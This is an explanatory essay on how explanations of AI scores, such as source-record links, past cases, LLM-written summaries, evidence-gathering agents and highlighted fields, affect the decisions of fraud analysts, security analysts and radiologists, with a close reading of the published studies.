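Past cases are a useful guide only while the conditions behind them last. Suppose 25 of the 34 approved purchases date from before October, when a gang began ordering cameras with stolen cards. If both frauds came after that, the fraud rate was 0 in 25 before October and 2 in 9 (22%) since. The overall rate of 5.9% would reassure the analyst even though approving had become risky. Nine purchases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the screen should at least separate old cases from new ones. Weerts and colleagues suggest filtering cases by time or using colour to show their age.

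The merchant should also label decisions made under different instructions. An approval from a rushed sale period, for example, may be a poor guide to an ordinary week. The screen should mark decisions made before a model update too, because a colleague who overruled the old model may have been correcting a fault that no longer exists.

If the team has often been wrong about a kind of purchase, the screen should show the outcomes before the share approved. "Analysts approved 34 of 40" encourages another approval, while "9 of the 34 approved proved fraudulent" would warn the analyst. The merchant could keep a bad decision on the screen if a senior analyst had added the correction and the reason for it, since analysts may learn more from a known mistake than from another routine approval.

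When past decisions look poor but too few outcomes are available to check them, as in child welfare, it is safer not to show them to reviewers. Supervisors can still study them, and reviewers who need guidance can use a written rule that the organisation is prepared to defend.

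## Letting the expert check the facts behind an explanation

Past cases can guide a decision only if the facts of the current case are right. The fraud analysts wanted an easy way to check those facts, and feature attribution doesn't provide one.

Suppose the list for the camera purchase includes the line "4 cards used from this device in 24 hours", in red. The records behind the line could be false, the program could have miscounted them, or the count could be right but weak evidence of fraud. To find out, the analyst needs to see the four payments.

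| Time | Card number | Name on card | Purchase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday, 22:40 | ending 2291 | J. Park | $18 memory card | Approved |
| Today, 21:05 | ending 8830 | J. Park | $900 camera | Bank refused: card expired |
| Today, 21:07 | ending 6174 (phone wallet) | J. Park | $900 camera | Buyer cancelled |
| Today, 21:12 | ending 4402 | J. Park | $900 camera | In review |

Shops often recognise a device by details such as its browser and settings, so they can record two identical office computers as one. That is unlikely here because every card has the same name on it.

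The count is wrong because the buyer used three cards and the program counted one of them twice. A phone wallet gives a card a substitute number, and 6174 is the substitute for the card ending 4402.

Even three cards are weak evidence of fraud here. A thief testing stolen cards would probably have cards in several names and try them within minutes, often on small purchases. This buyer tried an expired card and switched to another. If the four payments had been made under four different names, the same line would have been a good reason to decline the order.

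The list of payments exposes the counting error and helps the analyst judge what the count means. But the list comes from the same database as the feature, so it may not reveal a false record. To catch one, the analyst needs a second source, such as the customer or the bank, which is one reason escalations take so long. Child-welfare screeners already have a second source, the written referral. One screener who tried the tool built by Zytek and colleagues trusted the model less because the tool and the referral conflicted.

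### What the system has to store

A system that keeps only the number 4 can't show where it came from. To open the four payments with one click, it has to save several things when it scores the order:

- the identifiers of the payments it counted
- the rule it applied, which here is "different card numbers, same device, previous 24 hours"
- the version of that rule, since a developer may change it later
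- the values as they stood at the time, since a bank or customer may later reverse a payment

Recounting the payments when the analyst clicks is simpler but unreliable. If the analyst opens the camera order at 23:00, yesterday's payment has dropped out of the 24-hour window, and the screen shows three payments beside a stated count of four.

In *VBridge*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) built links of this kind for a model that predicts complications after surgery. All six clinicians who advised the team wanted to see the original records behind any feature that interested them. One said that finding those records by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes.

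The researchers created the model's features with a method called Deep Feature Synthesis, which builds each one from a chain of simple operations. For example, a chain might select a patient's heart-rate readings during surgery and then average them. The software keeps the chain, so it can trace the feature back to the readings.

An operation can produce thousands of readings, and a link to all of them would be little help, so VBridge also picks out the records that influenced the feature most. One clinician was more interested in stretches of unusual readings than in single ones, which could be measurement errors. The evaluation consisted of two case studies and interviews with four clinicians, so it doesn't show whether the links improved anyone's decisions.

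### Features that are hard to check

Some features are hard to check even with a link to their sources, because a reviewer can't tell what would make the features true or false.

| What the model receives | Why it is hard to check | What the screen could show |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-rate trend: 0.8 | Clinicians don't know what a high trend is | The heart-rate curve and the usual range for similar patients |
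| Age: 0; under 1: true; aged 1 to 3: false | Three lines describe one fact | "Age: under 1" |
| Child has siblings: false | The reviewer has to reword it first | "Child does not have siblings" |
| Payments in 30 days: 0 | Zero may mean no payments or no data | "No payments" or "No data received" |
| Reconstruction error: 2.7 | No record corresponds to it | The details that made the payment unusual |

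Overlapping features can also appear to contradict each other. The child-welfare model received each child's age both as a number and as a set of age groups, and one of these features could contribute a lot while another contributed almost nothing. Zytek and colleagues merged the age features into one line and added up their contributions. If "under 1" adds 30 points, "aged 1 to 3" adds 4 and the numeric age subtracts 6, the merged line adds 28.

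When developers fill gaps in the data, a reviewer may be unable to tell that a value was missing. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that replaces missing numbers with zero, on the grounds that no record of a payment means no payment. That is reasonable for a bank's own accounts, but a reviewer would see the same zero if a data feed had failed.

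The reconstruction error is a feature in Sharma's fraud model. A second program, trained only on legitimate payments, compresses each payment and then rebuilds it, and a large error means the payment is unusual in some way. In one of Sharma's cases, this error was one of the two features with the largest attributions, and an analyst would have had no record to open to check it.

Removing such a feature may make the model worse at ranking fraud above legitimate payments. Among payments with middling scores, adding the reconstruction error raised a measure of this ranking from 0.006 to 0.014, on a scale that ends at 1. Both figures are very low, and the feature didn't help across all payments. A developer could keep it in the model but tell the reviewer that this part of the score doesn't correspond to a fact anyone can check.

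### The case for verifiability

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer.

Their main example is a maze. An AI states that a route exists from the entrance to the exit, and draws it. Finding a route can take a long time, but a person can check the AI's route in seconds by tracing it. When answers are this easy to check, even a poor AI helps. Suppose it is right only 10% of the time, but people can always tell when it is. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone is then right 10% + (90% × 80%) = 82% of the time with the AI.

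Checking the drawn route can confirm that a route exists, but it can't rule one out, because another route may exist even if the drawn one runs through a wall. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them proves little. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each.

Feature attributions rarely let a reviewer verify the model's answer. The model can be wrong for a reason that looks sensible, so the reviewer has no cause to object. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a reviewer who notices this still has to work out the answer from scratch. Whether an attribution is enough also depends on the task. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise isn't enough to verify that a film review is favourable overall.

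Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether people and AI together did better than either alone. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five cases, and in all five the combination did better. In 21 of the other 24, including the 2021 fraud study, the combination did not do better. It did in the remaining three, but people did about as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

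The match is less impressive than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already public. The five successes also involved mazes, trivia and other tasks with definite answers, which differ from fraud review or sentencing in many ways besides verifiability.

No fact on the analyst's screen proves that an order is fraudulent, so by this argument a better explanation can help fraud review only to a limited extent. It can still remove a bad reason to decline an order, as the four payments did for the camera order, but that doesn't prove the order is genuine.

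### Why people skip checks

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the related idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. They ran five maze experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. Accepting one of those wrong answers counted as overreliance.

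| What the researchers varied or measured | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the maze | 340 | Explanations reduced overreliance on harder mazes, but not on easy ones |
| Difficulty of the explanation (two experiments) | 340 and 286 | Explanations that took less effort reduced overreliance more |
| Payment for a right answer | 114 | Higher payment reduced overreliance |
| The money value people put on an explanation | 76 | They valued explanations more if the maze was hard or the explanation easy |

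(The groups add up to more than 731, presumably because some participants' results count in more than one experiment.)

The result on the easy mazes may help explain why so many earlier studies found no benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to check it. The payment result matters for fraud analysts too, because a manager who counts orders per hour gives them an incentive not to check.

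Mazes are an ideal case for this theory because the answer is certain and anyone can trace a line. In real work, having the facts at hand may not be enough. In the test of displays for doctors treating injured children, a summary of the patient's condition alone brought no clear improvement.

### Evidence and written reasons in fact-checking

Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people recruited online to judge an AI's verdicts on public claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. Each person saw eight claims, each with a verdict of true or false, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents they could click to open. The AI's verdict was correct for half the claims, and its certainty was high for half and low for half.

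One group also saw written reasons for the verdict, and another saw written reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt. The third group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

| | Reasons for verdict | Reasons for certainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
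| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

People in all three groups could tell good verdicts from bad ones to some extent. The differences between the groups in how often they used the AI's verdict could easily be due to chance. The written reasons did change how much evidence people read. That may have saved them effort without harm, but the study was too small to rule out that they accepted modestly more wrong verdicts.

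Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. This fits the view that people rely on what they can check. However, every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show that access to evidence improved decisions. The researchers also told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable, so they didn't have to judge reliability, which is the hardest part of checking. Without source names, some participants took statistics as a sign of quality.

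A pilot version of the task asked people whether each claim was true, and they tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. The researchers changed the question and added the time limit to get people to consider the AI's output.

Outside such experiments, people often don't open the sources. Warren and colleagues cite studies of AI answers with web links in which 10% to 28% of people clicked, and one on health questions in which only about 7% did. In their own experiment, the documents opened inside the task, which probably explains much of the difference. A citation that nobody opens can still make an answer look well supported, so a fraud screen should show the four payments beside the claim instead of linking to another system.

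### When an eight-second check pays for itself

Suppose an analyst takes eight seconds to open and read the four payments, and an escalation takes about 600 seconds. If the analyst checks the payments only when about to escalate, the checks save at least as much time as they take if they make escalation unnecessary for one order in 75.

Making the check on every order is much less worthwhile. Over 500 orders it takes 4,000 seconds, as long as 6.7 escalations. When the analysts in the 2022 experiment saw only the score, they escalated 11 orders in 500, so the check would have to prevent seven of those 11 escalations to save time.

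Better decisions could also justify the time spent checking. If an analyst costs the merchant $36 an hour, an eight-second check costs 8 cents, and 1,000 checks cost $80. Under the 2022 cost weights, approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, so stopping one such fraud in 1,000 orders would cover the analyst's time. The remaining $220 would cover at most two genuine orders that analysts wrongly declined because of the check, at $80 each. The analyst's wages therefore matter less than whether the check leads to the right decision.

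Checking all six lines would take 48 seconds, longer than the 38 seconds analysts spent on an average order with the score alone. Most lines wouldn't be worth checking. The $900 order value, for example, is plainly true. And if an order has a 5% chance of being fraudulent and checking a line could raise that only to 8%, the check can't change the decision, because declining is cheaper only above about 21%. Ticks beside facts like these could make an order look well investigated when nobody has checked the one fact that matters.

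Making a check easier may not save time if analysts then check more often. If they now search the page for 40 seconds on one order in five, they spend an average of eight seconds per order. If a link cuts each check to eight seconds but they use it on every order, the average stays the same.

### Turning an attribution into prose

Some developers have a language model rewrite the attribution as a paragraph. Reviewers often like this, as the clinicians who preferred written reasons did. But a paragraph about the camera order would contain the same six facts as the list, unless the language model also received other records.

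The OCBC system looks for money mules, people whose bank accounts are used to pass on stolen money. It gives a language model the ten features with the largest SHAP values, along with a description of each feature and its typical and high values among other customers. It instructs the model to mention only those features and not to speculate. The analysts said the resulting paragraphs helped them quickly see whether an alert was plausible and notice warning signs they might not normally monitor.

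The share of reviewed alerts that proved to be mules rose from 61% under the bank's old rules to 89%. But the bank had also replaced the rules with a new classifier. Zhang and colleagues did not compare analysts working with and without the paragraphs, so the improvement is not evidence that the paragraphs helped.

The prose also contained mistakes. Evaluators rated three language models for factual accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5. The best scored 4.20 and the worst 2.55. Common errors included misreading the ratio of money in to money out and overstating SHAP values, sometimes tenfold. All 20 test cases were confirmed mules, so the test couldn't show how convincing the paragraphs would be about an innocent customer.

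In one published example, the explanation describes a customer as having "been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggests this could mean that criminals are using established accounts. The model's most important feature overall is the number of days since the customer's birth, so the 32 years may well be the person's age. A 32-year-old with a new account is a very different case from someone who has been a customer for 32 years. The customer did turn out to be a mule, so the outcome gave nobody a reason to question the statement.

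Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the case at hand. They added definitions of both to the instructions. In their example on liver disease, the text also explains that high levels of a certain enzyme may indicate liver damage. This is true, but it comes from the language model's general knowledge of medicine, and a reader could easily think the classifier had found it in the data. Users rated the text as easier to understand than the charts alone, but the researchers did not test the users' decisions.

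An expert can understand a text without knowing whether it is right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates an explanation's plausibility, or how sensible it seems, from its faithfulness to the model and its usefulness for a task. Prose made from an attribution can be unfaithful because the attribution misdescribes the model or because the prose misdescribes the attribution. Stronger language models would probably make fewer mistakes of the second kind. A program can also check every number in the text against the original data, but it would not catch the error in the sentence about 32 years if the number was right and the sentence misstated what it meant.

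### Agents that gather the evidence

An AI agent that can query other records may find facts the classifier never had. For the camera order, it could search the customer-service system and find the buyer's note that the camera is a present.

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026) studied an agent of this kind in a university's security operations centre, a team that watches the network for intrusions. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts during 14 months of fieldwork. Most alerts are harmless, but analysts still have to look up the outside address, the computer that contacted it and that computer's owner, all in separate systems. The agent did these searches and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It could read records but not change anything.

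Six experienced analysts used it voluntarily on 108 alerts and accepted its findings much more readily than its verdicts and recommended actions. They kept at least some of its text in 98 of their final reports (91%), but agreed with its verdict on only 67% of the alerts. In 34 reports, they deleted the action it recommended but usually kept most of the findings.

At first, the agent reported its search results as text. The results were correct, but analysts were reluctant to use them, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted, which the language model can't make up the way it can make up text. Analysts used the agent on three alerts in the month before the change and on 105 afterwards. They kept screenshots in 90% of the later reports.

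Some of this growth may have occurred because the researchers also revised the report layout and analysts learned to write their own instructions for the agent. Still, the reaction to the text-only version supports Fok and Weld's argument, since the analysts ignored correct information until they could check it at a glance.

The agent also lacked local knowledge. It marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were the same kind of alert, set off by a tool that students often run on their own devices. The analysts knew how common this was, but the agent's sources didn't include that information. A record of how the team had closed earlier alerts of the same kind might have supplied it.

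Two of the agent's mistakes show how checking can fail. In one report, it named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. Nothing set this address apart from the real findings, and the analyst learned it was made up only by asking where it had come from. In another report, the agent looked up malware that the alert mentioned as background and reported it as though it were on the computer under investigation, so even a genuine screenshot of that search would have been misleading.

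Nobody independently reviewed the closed alerts, so the study shows what analysts accepted but not whether they were right. The evidence on time is also weak, because analysts estimated that the agent saved them between 30% and 50% of their time, and the researchers had no timings of the same work done by hand.

Sharma's fraud agent, which did worse than the classifier's score alone, retrieved real evidence but drew wrong conclusions from it. In all eight cases where it disagreed with the classifier, it judged the payment legitimate because the nearest legitimate example was closer than the nearest fraudulent one. Six of those eight decisions were wrong. If the agent had more legitimate than fraudulent examples to search, the nearest legitimate one would tend to be closer for that reason alone. An analyst who checked the distances would have found them correct, but would also have needed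 to ask whether they showed that the payment was legitimate.

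## Arranging the screen so that attention goes where it is needed

A fraud analyst's page is already long, and links to source records, lists of past cases and lists of features all give the analyst more to read. The analysts in the 2022 experiment wanted less to search. They suggested to Amarasinghe and colleagues that the explanations could change the layout of the page instead of adding to it.

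Instead of showing the attribution as a list, a developer could direct attention by using it to choose which fields stand out on the page. But a bad layout can do more harm than a bad list, because an analyst can stop using a list but not the layout of the page. One of the three analysts stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result.

### Five ways to change the page

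The table compares five designs for the camera order.

| Design | What the analyst sees | What it saves | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate panel | A box of six features beside the full page | Nothing, unless the analyst then skips part of the page | Several seconds of extra reading |
| Highlighting in place | A coloured background behind the card history and the two addresses | Looking for the field that a reason refers to | The analyst may skip fields without a colour |
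| Reordering | The card history at the top of the page | Scrolling to the fields at the top | Fields are no longer where the analyst expects them |
| Collapsing the rest | Six open fields, with the others behind a button | Most of the reading and scrolling | The analyst may never see the decisive field |
| One window | Card history, addresses and past disputes together on one screen | Scrolling, and remembering facts from elsewhere on the page | Somebody has to decide what to leave out |

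When the program picks the wrong fields, an analyst can recover more easily if it highlights fields than if it collapses them. Highlighting leaves every field in view, so the analyst only has to glance at the ones the program missed. A collapsed field stays hidden until the analyst clicks on it, and nothing on the screen indicates that they should.

The single window doesn't need an attribution. A developer could choose its contents once, from the fields analysts say they use, and keep them in the same places for every order. A fixed layout would suit analysts who work quickly from habit, and the model's mistakes wouldn't affect it.

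People often find highlighting alone unsatisfying. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) asked people about explanations for spotting fake product reviews. The vast majority disliked highlighted words because the highlights weren't connected to any reasoning, though a few valued them for quick reading. Participants suggested marking fewer words and adding short notes on why each one mattered. On the fraud screen, a coloured delivery address could carry the note "differs from billing address".

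Readers who like highlights may rely on them to choose what to read. *TractorBeam* (2026) describes a tool that highlights passages in categories the reader defines. One participant imagined highlighting everything automatically and using the marks as a guide while reading. That would save time, but passages the tool missed would get less attention.

### Fields that moved the score and fields worth reading

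A layout that puts the fields with the largest attributions first could push the fact that would settle a case down the page. In the review band, the model has already used those fields and still can't separate fraudulent orders from genuine ones. The deciding fact may be one the model lacks, such as the buyer's note that the camera is a present, which therefore has no attribution. It may also be one the model handles badly, such as an unusual delivery instruction, which may have a small attribution because the model makes little use of it.

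Analysts may also have noticed the top features already. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the score didn't reduce regret because the model picked up the same signals as the analysts. If so, a highlight on the new card marks something the analyst would have checked anyway.

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes measuring a field's usefulness by how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with it. Suppose a merchant has many $100 orders with the same score, 15% of them fraudulent. With the cost weights from the 2022 experiment, the best policy is to approve them all. Now suppose a tenth of the orders go to a parcel-forwarding company, and 40% of those are fraudulent. Approving one of these has an expected cost of 40% × $300 = $120, and declining it has an expected cost of 60% × $80 = $48. Knowing the type of address therefore saves $72 on one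 order in ten, or $7.20 per order on average.

If the model already used this field well, orders with the same score would be equally likely to be fraudulent whatever the type of address, and the field would add nothing to the score. It would also add little to the analysts' own decisions if they already declined most of the forwarded orders. The merchant can make both comparisons from past orders with known outcomes, and they suggest different treatments:

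| | Analysts already use the field well | Analysts tend to overlook it |
|---|---|---|
| The score already reflects it | Leave it in its usual place | Highlight it, since it may explain why the score differs from the analyst's impression |
| The score doesn't reflect it | Keep it in view, whatever its attribution | Bring it forward if past orders show that it helps |

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* suggests designing explanations for the top-right box, where a field adds little to the AI's prediction but a lot to human decisions. In the review band, the bottom row may matter more, because those fields can separate orders that the score can't. But the calculation is based on an ideal decision-maker, so real analysts may gain less than it predicts.

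There is some evidence that this kind of selection helps. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, adapted SHAP to highlight the information that best complements human decisions. Showing people the AI's predictions with this version reduced their errors, compared with deciding without AI, by more than showing the predictions with ordinary SHAP did.

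### Learning from what analysts look up

Another way to choose fields is to learn from the ones analysts opened in earlier cases. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, built an assistant that does this for network-security alerts. It works in three steps:

1. The software records each investigation, including the type of alert, the groups of fields the analyst opened (such as packet counts) and the final decision.
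2. A program learns to choose groups as the analysts did. In the most successful version, a second program tries to tell the imitated choices from the recorded ones, and the first improves until they are hard to tell apart.
3. When a new alert arrives, the assistant suggests the groups to look at and shows their values with SHAP attributions.

Singh and colleagues had no records from real analysts, so they trained programs to simulate them. The programs received a large reward for a correct, confident answer and a small bonus for each new group they opened. Fraud analysts under time pressure have an incentive to open fewer groups, so the assistant might learn from their records to suggest fewer.

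The assistant's suggestions raised the simulated analysts' F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on another. In about 15 cases, a suggestion led a simulated analyst to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Singh and colleagues then tested the assistant with 13 people, only one of whom had used an intrusion-detection system. Each person classified four alerts on each of three screens.

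| Screen | Accuracy | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All fields | 65.4% | 187 s |
| Only the fields ContextBuddy chose | 86.5% | 142 s |
| The chosen fields, with the option to show all | 65.4% | 183 s |

The improvement on the second screen is large, but participants made only 52 decisions per screen. They got 34 right with all the fields and 45 with the chosen ones. Seven of the 11 additional right answers came from one kind of alert, a false alarm that the AI had low confidence in. Every participant got that kind wrong when shown all the fields.

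The gain disappeared when participants could bring the other fields back. The third screen always came last, so fatigue may partly explain this. Participants also said that switching between the two views felt like having two assistants, which could disagree about difficult alerts. Each set of fields had its own classifier and attributions, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from a shorter page and how much from a more helpful classifier.

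It also doesn't show that experts should lose access to the other fields. Beginners may have done worse with the full set because they didn't know what to look for, whereas an experienced analyst usually has a reason for opening another field.

An assistant trained on real analysts would also learn their blind spots. If a fraud team never reads delivery instructions, the assistant won't suggest them, even when they would reveal fraud. Learning from several analysts reduces this problem. In the simulation, ContextBuddy suggested groups that some analysts had rarely opened. The merchant could reduce the problem further by training only on decisions that proved correct.

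### Fitting explanations into existing work

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 publications and found that only a small share of the 87 core studies had evidence from working security teams. Most tested systems on public datasets or in simulations, which can't show whether an analyst would open a new panel during a shift.

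The review also describes how analysts cope with too many false alarms. They switch off whole categories of alerts, skim by severity, or rely too much on a tool's severity rating, so real attacks can get through. A collapsed page gives tired analysts another way to skim, because they can leave the details closed.

One response is to add the explanation to something analysts already use, as the university security team's agent did by drafting their usual report. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) describes an explanation for a detector that already gives analysts a diagram of a suspected attack. The diagram might show a web server starting a command shell, which then reads a password file. The explanation would colour the most important connections and add notes, for example that web servers rarely start shells.

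Dhanuka and Rastogi have not yet built this dashboard or tested it with analysts. They also found that standard explanation programs could select different connections after slight changes in their starting conditions, so an analyst who reopened an alert might see different lines coloured.

### Why heat maps help inspectors

The best evidence for directing attention comes from work with images. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to look for defects in pictures of 200 circuit boards. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. Workers in the explanation condition also saw a heat map of where the AI had detected possible defects. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with or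 without a heat map.

| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heat map | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI calls followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI calls overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

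Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on images with faults and images without them. The radiologists did not find more lesions with the heat map, so their improvement came from fewer false alarms. The reported rates imply that they correctly cleared about 77% of the healthy X-rays with the heat map and 68% without it.

Like the 2022 fraud experiment with its lists, these experiments compared the heat map with the score alone, but here the explanation improved decisions and took no extra time. This is probably because the evidence is visible where the heat map points. A worker who looks at the coloured area can see that a component is missing, while a fraud analyst who reads "card first seen 2 days ago" learns that the card is new but still has to judge whether there is fraud. People recruited online with no factory experience also gained 6.3 points of balanced accuracy from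 the heat maps, which suggests that using them took little expertise.

Inspectors needed to know where the fault was, because a low quality score doesn't show which of many small components is faulty, and finding it is most of the job. A fraud analyst, by contrast, usually knows where to find the card history but needs help judging what it means.

The AI was also right much more often than a fraud model can be in its review band. Its error rates work out to five wrong calls among the 200 boards and five among the 50 X-rays. Pointing to a suspected defect helps less when the suspicion is often wrong.

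The radiologists overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes with the heat map, which is some reason for caution, although that comparison rests on only about five X-rays. A fraud screen could most closely imitate the factory's success by pointing to facts that analysts can see for themselves, such as two addresses that don't match or one card counted twice.

### Whether people miss what is not marked

Radiologists have for years used computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on a scan. Eye-tracking studies differ on where radiologists look when it is on.

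In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI support. With AI support, they looked at the lesions for longer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and looked directly at less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%). They were better overall at telling cancers from healthy scans, and reading took about as long. They may have searched more efficiently, but overall accuracy can rise even if readers miss more of the cancers the AI didn't mark, as long as most of its marks are correct.

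Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found almost the opposite pattern in three radiologists reading chest X-rays. When a box correctly marked a lesion, their eyes reached it 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and looked at more of the lungs. They seem to have used the time they saved, and more, to check the rest of the lungs.

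That experiment also included 24 X-rays with lesions that no box marked. The reported rates imply that one radiologist found 16 of these without boxes on the screen and only 2 with them. The other two found slightly more with the boxes (17 instead of 14, and 13 instead of 11). The first radiologist was also the fastest, and gave the answer the boxes suggested on 94.6% of all the images. All three read the images with boxes before reading them without, and three readers are too few for a reliable average. Still, the results show that a team's average could hide a serious problem for one member.

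In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) tested students with no medical training. Each viewed 1,000 mammograms per session, 100 of which contained a cancer. Of these cancers, 60 had a box in the right place, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. When the boxes appeared together with the image, students missed 6% of the correctly marked cancers but far more of the others, and 29% overall. The experiment had no session without boxes, so it can't show how many of the other cancers the students would have missed anyway.

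Rarity seems to make the problem worse. *Worse in real life* (Kunar, Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) found that incorrect marks did more harm when people were searching for something rare. It also cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Fraud makes up 15% of the review band, so it isn't rare by this standard, but fraud that shows only in a collapsed field could be rare. An analyst who opened the collapsed fields a hundred times and found nothing would have good reason to stop opening them.

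### What a hidden field can cost

Suppose a merchant collapses most of the page and saves 15 seconds on each of 1,000 orders. That saves 4.2 hours, or $150 at $36 an hour. About 150 of the orders are fraudulent. If 5% of the frauds show only in the hidden fields and analysts miss them all, the merchant accepts 7.5 fraudulent orders. If each is a $100 order that costs the merchant $300, the total loss is $2,250, or 15 times the saving.

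This somewhat overstates the loss, because analysts also miss frauds when the evidence is visible. In the 2022 experiment, they caught only half of all frauds. If they would also have caught only half of the 7.5 on the full page, collapsing the fields costs $1,125, which is still more than seven times the saving. On these figures, the time saved covers the loss from at most one additional missed fraud in every 2,000 orders.

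A shorter page could make up the loss by improving other decisions. To recover the remaining $2,100 in the first calculation, analysts would have to catch seven other frauds or decline 27 fewer genuine orders. In the 2022 experiment, analysts declined 12% of genuine orders when they saw only the score. At that rate they would decline 102 of the 850 here, so declining 27 fewer would mean avoiding about a quarter of those mistakes. Radiologists' false alarms fell by slightly more than a quarter with heat maps, but nobody has shown a similar effect in fraud review.

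Highlighting is more likely to help. It may save only three or four seconds per order, but it should cause fewer misses because the analyst can still see the other fields.

### Finding the misses and preventing them

The merchant would be slow to notice this problem in its overall results. If collapsing fields lowered the share of frauds caught from 50% to 47.5%, the merchant would need more than 6,000 frauds on each version of the page to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If 15% of orders are fraudulent, that means about 42,000 orders per version.

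Tracing individual mistakes is much quicker. When a cardholder disputes an approved order, a senior analyst can look for the field that would have revealed the fraud and check whether it was open. A few cases with the evidence in the same collapsed field would justify opening that field by default. The analyst should examine some genuine orders in the same way, without knowing which orders were fraudulent, because almost any order looks suspicious to someone who knows it was fraudulent.

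The merchant can also plant test orders whose only warning sign is in a collapsed field. Kunar describes a similar study in a clinic, which added a mammogram with a known cancer to the normal workload. Trained readers missed the cancer 30% of the time. Before any real fraud gets through, test orders can reveal an analyst who, like the fastest radiologist, relies heavily on the marks.

One safeguard is to let people search before they see the marks. In Kunar's second experiment, students first judged each mammogram without boxes, then saw it again with any boxes and could change their answer. They missed 21% of cancers this way, compared with 29% when the boxes appeared immediately, and raised no more false alarms. However, they missed more of the correctly marked cancers (11% instead of 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their minds. A fraud analyst could similarly read a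 standard page, choose a provisional answer, and then see the highlights. The extra step might use up the time that the highlights save, so it may be worthwhile only for expensive orders.

When the marks were optional, students in Kunar's first experiment chose to see them for only 34% of images and missed more cancers than when the marks appeared automatically. A button that reveals collapsed fields may be used just as rarely, so the software should sometimes open them automatically. It could do this for a random sample of orders, for any unusual value, and for any field the model doesn't use.

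The label on a collapsed section matters too. *The message matters* found that changing a detection program's recommendation affects how many rare cancers people find. The label "No warning signs" would discourage an analyst from opening the section, and would be misleading if the model had never used those fields. "Delivery instructions and 2 customer messages, not included in the score" would give the analyst a reason to open it.

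## Testing whether the explanation helps

A merchant that adds a panel of similar orders or a link to source records can't tell from earlier studies whether either will help its own analysts make better decisions. To find out, it needs an application-grounded evaluation, a test that uses the real experts, task and data. The merchant chooses the outcome it wants to improve, picks the screens to compare, randomly assigns orders to them and works out how many reviews it needs. It then trains the analysts, measures their decisions and interviews them.

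### Choosing the outcome

The merchant should name one main outcome before the test. If it checks ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" change even when the explanation does nothing.

In fraud review, the main outcome could be percent dollar regret, which weights each mistake by its cost. If the analysts have time to spare, the merchant can also include review time, converted into money. A merchant with a full queue might set a maximum delay instead.

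Analysts' priorities shift with the client and the season, so test instructions should be the same for every screen. Otherwise, a change in priorities could look like an effect of the explanation.

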